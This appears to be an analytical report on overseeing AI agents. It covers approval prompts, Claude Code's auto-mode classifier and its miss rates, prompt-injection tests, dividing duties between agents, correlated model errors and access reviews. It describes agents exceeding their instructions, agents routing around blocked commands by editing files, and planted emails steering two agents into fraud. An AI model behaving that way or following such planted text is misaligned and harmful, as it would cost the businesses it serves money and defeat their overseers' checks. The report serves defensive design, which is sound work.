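*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the reports cover only failures, we can't use them to estimate how often automatic approval goes wrong, but they do show that some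 prompts give even an attentive user too little information to judge the command.

### What other studies find

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, university researchers Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle approval prompts. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default (some chose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so actual review is probably less careful than these figures suggest.

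Developers who carefully review their agents' code don't seem to be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, about half of whom carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who reported none (70% against 43%). That gap persisted after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents, so awareness training alone looks like a poor remedy.

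*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) used recorded decisions to track people who review code changes written by agents. Their approval rate for these changes rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their reviews, while their approval rate for human-written changes fell. The agent-written changes didn't get smaller, and the reviewers' experience explained the rise better than the passage of time did. The reviewers may have become careless, or they may have learned which agent-written changes deserve trust.

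People can do considerably better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session was short, and supervising was the participants' only job, whereas Anthropic's testers were busy with coding. The actions were also milder. Most participants approved an unrequested call to confirm a flight, which they may well have wanted.

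These percentages can't be assumed to hold for periodic access reviews. An approval prompt interrupts someone who wants the agent to finish, and it concerns one action that will happen within seconds. A review gives a responsible person a list of permissions, usually with days to work through it, and an excessive permission causes no harm until someone misuses it. But both tasks involve many items, most of them acceptable, with little information about each, so reviewers may be similarly inattentive, though not necessarily at the same rate.

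### How the classifier decides

Claude Code applies the user's rules before it calls the classifier, and most reads and edits inside the project folder run without a check. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast, answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

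The second stage makes the system usable by blocking fewer harmless actions, but it also misses more actions that go beyond the agent's instructions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

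The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. When it blocks an action, the agent gets a reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

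In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's shared history.

### What the classifier misses

Miss rates depend heavily on how clearly the user sets a task's limits. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling jobs or deleting old files. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks on a later version and on the automatic checkers in Codex and Qwen Code, two rival coding agents. The table compares the two papers' results for Claude Code with Anthropic's own.

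| Actions tested | Share that auto mode let through |
|---|---|
| Invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Invented attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research, after Anthropic's fixes | 7% |
| Clearly dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | 17% |
| Ambiguous tasks, later version (Yang and colleagues) | 54% |
| Ambiguous tasks, early version (Ji and colleagues) | 81% |

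Part of the 81% comes from actions that never reached the classifier. More than a third of the agents' changes were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allowed without a check. For example, when the usual deletion command was unavailable, agents often edited the file that recorded which items existed. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70%.

The 54% figure is based on only 24 actions. When the researchers reran the same checker twice, it missed 10 of them and then 16. Codex missed 93% of its own agent's out-of-scope actions, and Qwen Code missed 80%. All three also blocked some authorised work.

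But these may not be the checkers' mistakes. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rates on the same actions fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked legitimate work less often. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions would be.

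Without tool results, the classifier can lack facts it needs. For example, a command to cancel job 8841 doesn't show who owns the job. In a version of the checker that could run with any model, adding tool results when the scope was stated reduced the share of missed job cancellations from 60% to 4%. But those results could also contain an attacker's text. A reasonable compromise is for ordinary software to look up the one fact the check needs. Before commands that discard work, Claude Code checks for unsaved changes itself and passes the answer to the classifier.

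In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attack attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode. This is stronger evidence for the models' resistance than for the classifier's effectiveness. Even without the classifier, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, while a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one.

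Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that constant prompts don't work but notes that an 11% miss rate is still a risk. Willison describes an attack that a classifier might miss because the command looks like ordinary setup. The agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some model files with a named program before running the tests, and that program steals data. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm, which is also the aim of the earlier permission controls.

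### Why people reject plans more often

Users reject 39% of plans, about thirteen times the rate for single commands. Part of the difference arises because users decline a plan in Claude Code by choosing "No, keep planning", which lets them ask for changes. Many of these rejections were probably requests for a better plan, not discoveries of danger. Plans may also contain more mistakes than commands do. The difference in rates therefore doesn't prove that users examine plans thirteen times as carefully.

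Still, there are good reasons to expect users to pay closer attention to a plan than to a single command. They see the plan once, before the work starts, and it describes the whole approach in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted. Judging a single command may require technical knowledge that they lack, and the command reveals little about its purpose. The developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues most often stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% did so because of a risky command.

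Approving a plan can't replace later checks, because the agent may read a malicious email while carrying out the plan. In Claude Code, one way of approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode, so the user may see few prompts after that. Software should therefore use the approved plan to limit the agent's later calls, as Progent uses a user's request to create policies that limit calls.

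### Designing prompts that people can use

Asking less often can catch more. Let $s$ be the share of harmful actions that produce a prompt and $d$ the share of those that the person refuses. The person then stops a share $s \times d$ of all harmful actions. If prompts for everything reduce $d$ to 5%, as in the later part of the testers' sessions, the result is 5%. If fewer prompts keep $d$ at 17%, the system does better whenever

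$$s > \frac{0.05}{0.17} \approx 29\%.$$

A filter that sends even a third of the harmful actions to a fresh reviewer would therefore work better than asking a person to approve every action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of a reviewer who tires, not a study of real reviewers.

But this can't raise the total above 17%, so the number of prompts is only part of the problem. Yan also tried a model that handled routine actions and left participants with 10 prompts instead of 18. The model passed all seven unrequested actions on to participants, who blocked 53.9% of them, no more than the people who had seen every action. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result suggests that reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to improve people's judgement.

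The remaining prompts should appear where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and an ask rule in Claude Code still produces a prompt in auto mode. The invoice agent should ask about changes to bank details, but not about the 40 daily payments. Nobody is there at night to answer its requests, so they can wait until morning.

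The content of an approval prompt matters as much as its timing. A prompt that reads "update_supplier, record 2214" gives the head of accounts payable almost nothing to judge. A useful one would show the packaging firm's old and new account numbers and state that the new one came from an email received at 9:12, that nobody has recorded a phone call to the firm, and that €4,200 will go to the new account on Friday. Software should take these facts from the tool call and the company's records, not from the agent's description. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review. Showing changes gives people something specific to check, though this finding doesn't prove that it makes them careful.

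Letting users set their own rules in advance may not avoid prompts. Yan asked a third group to choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and the group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. These categories may be too broad to decide on in advance. A narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one named recipient, is easier to judge. The system shouldn't create such rules automatically after a run of approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, as Salerno and colleagues point out.

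A company can also watch for reviewers who have stopped paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether people spend less time on each decision while their approval rate stays the same, and rotating them between tasks. An experienced reviewer can recognise a routine request quickly, so short decision times don't prove carelessness. Planted requests, like the planted errors suggested earlier for access reviews, would be a better test.

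## Dividing duties among agents and people

Separation of duties divides work between parties from the start, rather than relying on one person at the last moment as an approval prompt does. In *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, a dissertation that surveys research on the subject, Groll (2025) writes that organisations do this to make fraud harder, to stop employees from accidentally making serious or even illegal mistakes, and to comply with laws such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

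### Static and dynamic rules

In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model for protecting commercial data in which each user has a list of permitted operations, and somebody certifies by hand that the lists keep conflicting duties apart. Later researchers objected that this took too much work and was too rigid, since an employee who ordered goods could never inspect a delivery, even of goods a colleague had ordered.

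Clark and Wilson's rule is static, meaning that nobody may hold conflicting permissions at all. Groll gives the usual notation,

$$\text{sod}(\{p_1, \dots, p_n\},\, k),$$

which means that no group of fewer than $k$ users may hold all $n$ permissions between them. For the manufacturer, the permissions are editing bank details and releasing payments, and $k = 2$.

Checking such rules directly can take a lot of computation in a large organisation, so many systems apply them to roles, which are bundles of permissions for a type of job. If "supplier clerk" and "payer" are mutually exclusive roles, nobody may hold both. This is quick to check but can miss a conflict. For example, if the finance department's standard role also lets people release payments, a supplier clerk who holds it can edit an account and pay into it without holding the "payer" role.

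A dynamic rule lets one party hold both permissions but restricts how it uses them.

| Type of rule | What it forbids | Effect on an invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Holding both permissions | It can never do both jobs |
| Simple dynamic | Having both active at once | It can do both jobs, but not in the same session |
| Object-based | Taking conflicting steps on the same object | If it changed a supplier's account, it can't pay that supplier |
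| History-based | Taking every step of a process for one object | It can do some of the steps for a supplier, but not all |

A known loophole in the simple dynamic rule lets a user log out and log in again with the other role. An agent that starts a new session for every task would do this repeatedly in normal operation.

Object-based rules are stronger, but they depend on the choice of object. Here the object has to be the supplier. A rule based on the invoice would miss the fraud that matters most, because the false account number enters the register before any invoice arrives. The company must also decide how far back to look. If two interchangeable agents share the work and the rule counts every past edit, neither can pay a supplier once both have edited its record. Counting only the latest edit avoids this deadlock.

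### Finding the rules and keeping them current

Of the 88 publications in Groll's survey, only six deal with how organisations manage rules for dividing duties. Most of the others assume that somebody has already written the rules. Groll and colleagues therefore interviewed seven specialists at six organisations with between 300 and 33,000 employees. They found that the necessary knowledge is split between compliance staff, who understand the law, and the people who run each application, who understand its permissions. Groll's framework assigns each group the tasks it has the knowledge to do.

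1. Compliance staff define a few classes of work, such as "payment transactions" and "internal audit", and mark in a matrix which classes nobody may combine.
2. Application owners assign each permission to a class. Harmless permissions, such as access to the office Wi-Fi, go into a neutral class that conflicts with nothing.
3. The identity team's software combines the classes and the matrix into a list of conflicting permissions, and enforces it.
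4. Application owners add individual rules for conflicts that the matrix misses, with a written reason for each.

Maintainers need to update only the matrix when a law changes and only the assignments when an application changes. In data from a large financial company, 14 classes and 32 matrix entries were enough to express 12,295 separate rules. This is good evidence that the framework reduces maintenance, but the evaluation did not measure whether the rules prevent fraud.

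The framework should carry over to agents fairly well, because it classifies permissions rather than whoever holds them. A company that has already classified its payment system can check a new agent for conflicts before connecting it. Very general tools are more difficult. A tool that runs any database command can both edit a supplier's record and release a payment, so it belongs to two conflicting classes. The company has to split such a tool or withhold it from the agent.

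### The invoice process with two agents

Suppose the manufacturer divides its invoice agent in two.

| Party | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Records agent | Read the mailbox, read supplier records, edit bank details |
| Payment agent | Read the mailbox, read purchase orders, mark invoices as matched, read supplier records, release payments |
| Accounts clerk | Phone the supplier and record the call |
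| Head of accounts payable | Approve a change of bank details if the supplier has more than €10,000 in open orders |

A thief with the records agent's credential can no longer release money, and a thief with the payment agent's credential can pay only registered accounts. But a fraudster can still trick the records agent into registering a false account, then wait for the payment agent to pay the next genuine invoice into it.

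The approval threshold limits that loss. Suppose the suppliers above the threshold account for €780,000 of the company's €900,000 in open orders. If the clerk's phone calls don't expose the fraud, a fraudster could divert at most €120,000 without the head's approval.

That figure assumes orders stay the same. A supplier with €2,000 in open orders on the day of the change might receive a €50,000 order a week later. The payment system should therefore keep its own total of payments to each changed account, and hold any payment that would take the total above €10,000 until the head approves the account.

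This manufacturer has only about one change of bank details a quarter, so the head could approve every change without a threshold. A threshold makes more sense for a company with dozens of changes a week, where someone who had to approve them all might stop reading them.

### When two agents are really one party

Separation of duties depends on two parties seldom making the same mistake or conspiring. If each of two clerks accepts one forged request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one in a hundred.

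Even for people, this assumption has had little testing. Groll discusses a 2014 article by Oskar Engdahl, who argued that the two-person principle rested mainly on common sense and that nobody had studied whether it worked. Employees may skip a check to avoid a quarrel with a colleague or to protect their careers. From earlier research and criminal cases in Swedish banking, Engdahl derived two conditions for a real check. The two people should be independent of each other but answer to a third party that backs them. Both should also have to carry out the task, rather than one doing it and the other reviewing it.

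Two agents can have much more in common than two clerks do, although an agent might be more willing to criticize than a junior clerk because it has no career to protect.

The two agents often have the same operator. An administrator who can rewrite both agents' instructions effectively has both sets of permissions, even though the log shows two accounts. Anyone can create a second agent in minutes, so a rule that requires two users is easy to satisfy without involving a second person. The rule should count the people who control the agents. In the example, the head of accounts payable owned the original invoice agent. If the head owns both new agents and approves the changes, one person controls the whole process. To avoid this, the purchasing department could own the records agent and the treasurer could own the payment agent.

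If two agents share a memory, their checks may not be independent. For example, if the records agent mistakenly writes "new account confirmed" in notes that the payment agent reads, the payment agent may treat the note as independent confirmation.

The two agents may also read the same malicious text. Both of the manufacturer's agents read the mailbox, so an attacker can use a single email to instruct one to change an account and the other to ignore the discrepancy, without the agents having to conspire. Malicious text can also reach an agent indirectly, as the planted note reached the coordinator in Alhindi's payment team.

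Finally, if both agents run on the same model, an attacker's message that fools one has a good chance of fooling the other. The obvious remedy is to use two different models, and several studies have measured how much that helps.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that two checkers accept, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that the share of false claims that both accept is

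$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

One study tested 15 open-weight models on the same true and false statements. It used the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. With one type of probe, choosing two models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. That share varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

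The formula shows why switching model families helps so little. If both checkers accept 10% of forged requests, a correlation of 0.36 means that 4.2% get past both. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Halving each checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 2.0%. When a company chooses a second model, accuracy therefore matters more than who made it.

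Adding more models also gives diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. For human annotators, Kohli's equivalent number of independent judges ranges from 4.0 to 5.8 across three datasets, which suggests that people also share mistakes, but fewer of them. This comparison may favor people, because the "correct" answers were the majority votes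 of human annotators.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%, so testing models two at a time can understate how often a large group fails together. A vote among these models could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. The 5.2% doesn't measure how often errors would go unnoticed, because models that give different wrong answers visibly disagree. A mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure by all 67 models.

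However, different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happens more with accurate models than with weak ones. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection between them. Buying models from two vendors therefore doesn't guarantee independent answers.

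These studies used test questions rather than payment requests, and none included an attacker. An attacker can look for a message that both models get wrong, which pushes the joint failure rate towards its maximum, the error rate of the better model. The manufacturer could measure its own joint failure rate by sending forged change requests to a test copy of the system and counting how many get past both agents.

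Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no known answers. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they must have made a shared error. The check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers, depending on the dataset. It can't find the rest, in which both models accept the false claim and reject its opposite.

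### Permissions that combine across agents

Even if the two agents never make the same mistake, their permissions can combine. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) gives a method for finding such combinations by drawing the agents as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. If two agents can message each other directly, arrows run both ways, because a reply can also contain instructions. An agent's reach is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can get to by following the arrows.

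For the manufacturer, the graph has one arrow:

records agent → (supplier register) → payment agent

| Agent | Its own permissions | Permissions within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Records agent | 3 | 3 + 5 − 2 shared = 6 |
| Payment agent | 5 | 5 |
| Either agent, if they share a memory | 3 or 5 | 6 |

The records agent can reach the same six permissions that the undivided invoice agent had. Reviewing each account separately would miss this, because neither account breaks the static rule.

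The count overstates the danger somewhat. The records agent can influence where a payment goes, but it can't make the payment agent pay without an invoice that matches an order. Parisel presents reach as a deliberately conservative measure and treats a long reach as a reason to look more closely.

The method then searches the graph for three patterns, which Parisel calls collusion even though the agents need not intend anything.

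- An agent can approve another agent's access and can also influence that agent. The records agent fits this pattern if the company treats an entry in the register as approval to pay that account.
- An agent that needs an approval can influence the agent that gives it. In Parisel's worked example, one agent writes the evidence that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release a file to the first. Both agents stay within their individual limits.
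- Agents linked by arrows can reach two areas that the company's policy says must stay apart.

An arrow counts only if the resources involved are far enough apart in the organisation. If $D$ is the depth in the organisation chart of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and $F$ is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2, the distance between them is

$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}.$$

In Parisel's example, the threshold is about 0.22, the distance between sensitive resources in finance and engineering. Two resources within finance are at most $2 \times 2^{-5} \approx 0.06$ apart in that organisation chart. If the manufacturer used the same chart and threshold, and finance owned the mailbox, the orders and the supplier register, the method would ignore the arrow in the table above and miss the invoice fraud. The manufacturer would need a much lower threshold, which would also flag many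 harmless links.

Parisel tested the method only on an invented company. The method doesn't account for timing, and it gives reading a file and deleting it the same weight in the distance calculation. The computation is easy, since 100 agents with 50 permissions each require comparing at most about 25 million pairs. Finding out what every agent can read and write, and keeping that information up to date, is likely to be much harder.

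### Reads that add up to a secret

Read access can also cause harm when an agent combines information from several documents. Suppose the payment agent processes a law firm's bill for advice on redundancies, a surveyor's bill for valuing the northern plant, and a haulier's quote for moving its machines. The agent needs to read each document to do its job, but together they reveal that the company plans to close the plant, which only the board is supposed to know. A clerk might notice this too, but an agent that remembers every invoice could reveal the plan to any manager who asks whether something is happening at the plant.

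Surapani and colleagues distinguish two records a system would need to prevent this. One shows who passed authority to whom, and the other shows where information came from and where it can go. Ordinary permission checks use only the first, and here every step was authorised.

A rule based on an agent's access history could help. For example, an agent that had read the redundancy bill would lose access to property documents for the rest of the task. But the restriction also has to cover any other agent that receives the information. Otherwise the first agent could leave a note about the bill in shared memory, and a second agent with access to the property documents could combine the two.

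Someone also has to foresee which combinations of documents are sensitive. Twenty categories of document form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and nobody will assess them all. A company can realistically protect only a few known secrets, such as a planned closure, by keeping the related documents away from general-purpose agents.

Some data is sensitive only when combined, so database researchers split it among several cloud databases. Groll notes that some of them also call this separation of duties, but leaves it out of the survey because it divides data rather than responsibilities. The split gives no protection if one agent can query all the databases. It can also make an agent less useful, because companies often want agents to compare documents. For instance, an agent that can read only one supplier's documents can't notice that another supplier has billed for the same delivery.

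### What a real second party costs

The manufacturer can make its two agents more independent in several ways.

| Remedy | What it adds | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model for each agent | Some protection against one model's particular mistakes | Shared errors, and text written to fool both | A second model to buy and test, and more false alarms |
| A fixed check in the payment system | The same rule every time, whatever an email says | False data in the register, or a mistake in the rule | Programming, and delays to some genuine payments |
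| A person who phones the supplier | Information from outside the email | A careless check, or a convincing impostor on the phone | Staff time, and no changes overnight |
| Limits on what passes between agents | Fewer ways for planted text to spread | False values in permitted fields | Lost context, and more exceptions for staff |

Requiring a second model's approval can roughly double the number of genuine payments delayed. If each model wrongly refuses 5% of genuine payments, one model delays 2 of the 40 payments a day. If both must approve each payment and their mistakes are independent, they delay about 4. The more independent the models are, the more fraud they catch together, but the more genuine payments they delay.

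For changes to bank details, the phone call is the best of these remedies, even though human approval did poorly in the earlier evidence. People who approve commands often have only the agent's request to go on, whereas the clerk hears from the supplier by calling a number already on file. The call also meets Engdahl's condition that both parties take part in the task. At one change a quarter, it takes perhaps an hour a year. The clerk should call before the records agent proposes anything, so that the clerk isn't just confirming the agent's conclusion.

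As a fixed check, the payment system could hold every payment to a changed account for five working days and send a notice to the supplier's old contact address. Suppliers that really did change banks would be paid a few days late, but this would happen only about four times a year. A fraudster who had taken over the supplier's mailbox could intercept an emailed notice, so it should go by post or to a second contact.

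Limiting the data flow matters most for the payment agent, which doesn't need to read whole emails. A program like the one that replaced Alhindi's email-reading agent can pass it only the fields it needs. Corrections such as "please ignore our first invoice" would then have to go to a separate inbox that a clerk reads.

After these changes, a second model has little left to do in the payment process. It is more useful for judgements that no database can settle, such as whether "12 pallets of protective inserts" on an invoice means the same goods as "foam packaging" on the order. A wrong answer there results in one disputed invoice, so an undetected error shared by both models is much easier to tolerate than one involving a change of bank account.

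## How well people carry out access reviews

Dividing duties between two agents stops working if someone later gives one agent the other's permissions. An access review should catch such a change, along with permissions that people and programs no longer need. Companies have long run these reviews on employees' accounts, and the available measurements come from those reviews.

### From export to revocation

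Organizations usually run access reviews as campaigns, in which many reviewers each work through their own list by a shared deadline.

1. The identity team exports the permissions from each system in scope, such as the payment system and the supplier register. The export is a snapshot, so it misses anything that somebody grants the next day.
2. Software matches each account to an employee or, for the invoice agent, to its owner. It also replaces technical names such as "FI_AP_07" with a description, if anyone has written one.
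3. The team gives each permission a reviewer.
4. The reviewers receive their lists and choose "keep" or "revoke" for every line.
5. The team reminds the people who haven't answered, and applies a rule to the lines that remain undecided.
6. Administrators, or software connected to each system, remove the revoked permissions.
7. A second export confirms that the permissions have gone, and the team files the decisions for the auditors.

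What a reviewer is likely to know depends on who is chosen in step 3. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, distinguishes between reviews done by the user's manager, the role's owner, the application's owner and the data's owner. A manager knows what an employee does but may not know what "FI_AP_07" allows, while the application's owner knows what it allows but may never have met the employee.

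Managers can review their staff's access only if the organization knows who reports to whom. UNSW, an Australian university, takes reporting lines from its personnel system at one point in time and asks managers to correct any that are wrong, according to its staff page *User Access Review*.

If a company keeps permissions that a manager hasn't decided on, a manager who ignores the whole list has in effect approved all of it. *User Resistance to the Access Review Component of SailPoint IdentityIQ by Managers* (Mudzunga, 2022) describes a South African bank where the software automatically removes the staff's access if their manager lets a review expire. This protects the bank from neglected reviews, but employees may lose access they need because their manager was on holiday.

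Step 6 can also fail without anyone noticing. If the payment system isn't connected to the review software, a decision to revoke access only creates a request for an administrator to remove it. The review's records will show the access as revoked even if the administrator never acts on the request, which is why the second export is worth doing.

### What 855 reviewers decided

*Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021), reprinted in Groll's dissertation, gives detailed figures from a real campaign at a company that had more than 15,000 employees and reviewed access every quarter. Kern (2026), in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM*, identifies the company as a large telecommunications provider. In the campaign, 855 reviewers received 71,464 lines, each showing one permission held by one employee. The lines covered 10,891 employees and 13 applications.

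| Decision | Lines | Share of all lines | Share of decided lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 67,116 | 93.9% | 98.7% |
| Revoked | 887 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Undecided | 3,461 | 4.8% | |

The average reviewer had 84 lines to review and revoked one. Reviewers left almost four times as many lines undecided as they revoked. Groll attributes the undecided lines to circumstances such as illness and technical problems.

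Reviewers in the telecoms campaign kept 98.7% of the lines they decided on and 93.9% of the lines they received. Critics of access reviews often claim that reviewers approve more than 95% of what they see, and this campaign is the nearest thing to a measurement of that claim. The first figure is above 95% and the second is below it. The claim has no clear source, and one campaign at one company can't support a general figure.

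### How much excess the reviewers missed

A 98.7% approval rate would be appropriate only if about that share of permissions were sound, which Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) doubt in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*. They asked ten identity specialists in Germany, with 5 to 19 years of experience, what share of permissions in medium and large organisations is excessive. The average answer was 22.8%.

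Baumer and colleagues contrast this estimate with the 1.2% of permissions that the telecoms reviewers revoked. If 22.8% of the 71,464 permissions were excessive, or about 16,300, the 887 revocations removed at most 5.4% of the excessive ones.

The 5.4% figure is a weak inference. It relies on the specialists' estimates rather than counts, and they weren't asked about the telecoms company. Seven of the ten were consultants or engineers who work for many clients, and clients with well-managed permissions may have less reason to hire them. The estimates also varied, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points.

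The quarterly schedule is a further problem, because earlier campaigns may already have removed most of the excess. Let $x$ be the excessive share just before each campaign, $d$ the share of the excess that reviewers catch, and $g$ the share of permissions that become excessive between campaigns, for example because people change jobs. If the level of excess is stable, each campaign removes about as much as has built up since the last one:

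$$d\,x = g.$$

The left side is also the share of permissions that reviewers revoke (ignoring mistaken revocations). So in a stable company, the revocation rate equals the rate at which new excess appears, however good the reviewers are. A steady rate of 1.2% per quarter could come from reviewers who catch 90% of the excess in a company where 1.3% of permissions are excessive, or from reviewers who catch 5% of it in a company where 24% are excessive.

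Some of the telecoms approvals were wrong. Groll and colleagues developed a method for detecting suspicious approvals and applied it to one large application, where specialists confirmed 30 of the 33 approvals it flagged. They had set the method to flag only a few cases, so 30 is a minimum, and it is a tiny share of the application's 34,744 approvals.

Counting excess permissions accurately means asking someone about each one, which companies seldom have time to do. Kern looked for unusual access at a large maker of pharmaceutical technology and found 1,157 cases in which an employee held a role that colleagues with similar jobs usually lacked. Specialists at the company checked a selection of these cases and agreed that it probably included excessive access, but counting all the excessive cases would have taken too much of their time.

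### A review with known answers

An experiment can avoid the counting problem by deciding in advance which permissions are excessive. Baumer and colleagues recruited 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, and asked each to play the head of a marketing department. The department had 160 permissions to review, of which 80 were excessive.

The students received one page describing the department's three teams and what each does. It contained everything they needed, although some lines took a little thought. For instance, according to the page, graphic designers need a Photoshop licence, and a trainee had moved from graphic design to the social media team. The students took 22 minutes on average, or about eight seconds per line.

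Baumer and colleagues describe a review mathematically as revoking a subset $R$ of the permissions $G$ that employees hold, which leaves $G \setminus R$. A review succeeds if it lowers the share of permissions that are excessive without making access less accurate overall. They report three measures.

| Measure | What it means | Before the review | After the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | The excessive share of the permissions that employees hold | 50% | 21.6% |
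| False omission rate | The share of the permissions employees lack that they actually need | 0% | 2.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | The average of two shares: needed permissions that employees hold, and unneeded ones that they don't | 87.2% | 91.2% |

None of these states directly how much of the excess the students caught. That can be worked out from balanced accuracy and the average number of revocations, which was 70.3. Let $c$ be the number of excessive permissions a student revoked and $w$ the number of needed ones revoked by mistake. The invented department also had 232 permissions that nobody held and nobody needed, so

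$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{80-w}{80} + \frac{232+c}{312}\right), \qquad c + w = 70.3.$$

With a balanced accuracy of 91.2%, $c$ is about 61 and $w$ is about 9. The average student therefore caught 76% of the excessive permissions and wrongly revoked 12% of the needed ones.

The 232 unused permissions make two of the measures look better than they should. Balanced accuracy is already 87.2% before any review, because it counts all 232 as correct. They also lower the false omission rate, so that losing one needed permission in nine gives a rate of only 2.9%. Balanced accuracy does penalize wrong revocations heavily, since each one cancels the benefit of almost four correct ones (312/80 = 3.9). Even so, 99 of the 102 students improved the department's permissions by the paper's standard. Of the three who failed, one kept every permission and another revoked them all.

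The students caught three quarters of the excessive permissions, a far higher share than the 13.6% of dangerous commands that testers blocked in Anthropic's study of approval prompts. However, the students had no other work to do, and their mistakes harmed nobody. If the telecoms company did have 22.8% excessive permissions and its reviewers had performed exactly like the students, they would have revoked about 18,000 of the 68,000 lines they decided, and about 6,000 of those revocations would have removed access an employee needed. No company would tolerate that every quarter, so part of the students' success came from revoking more readily than a working manager could.

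Most of this evidence comes from a small group of connected researchers. Groll, Kern and Baumer all did their research at or with the University of Regensburg, and all three have worked for Nexis, a company that sells access review software. The experiment used Nexis's product. A vendor benefits if people believe that ordinary reviews work badly, but the experiment's main finding, which concerned the software's default answers, did little to promote the product.

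### Setting a default answer

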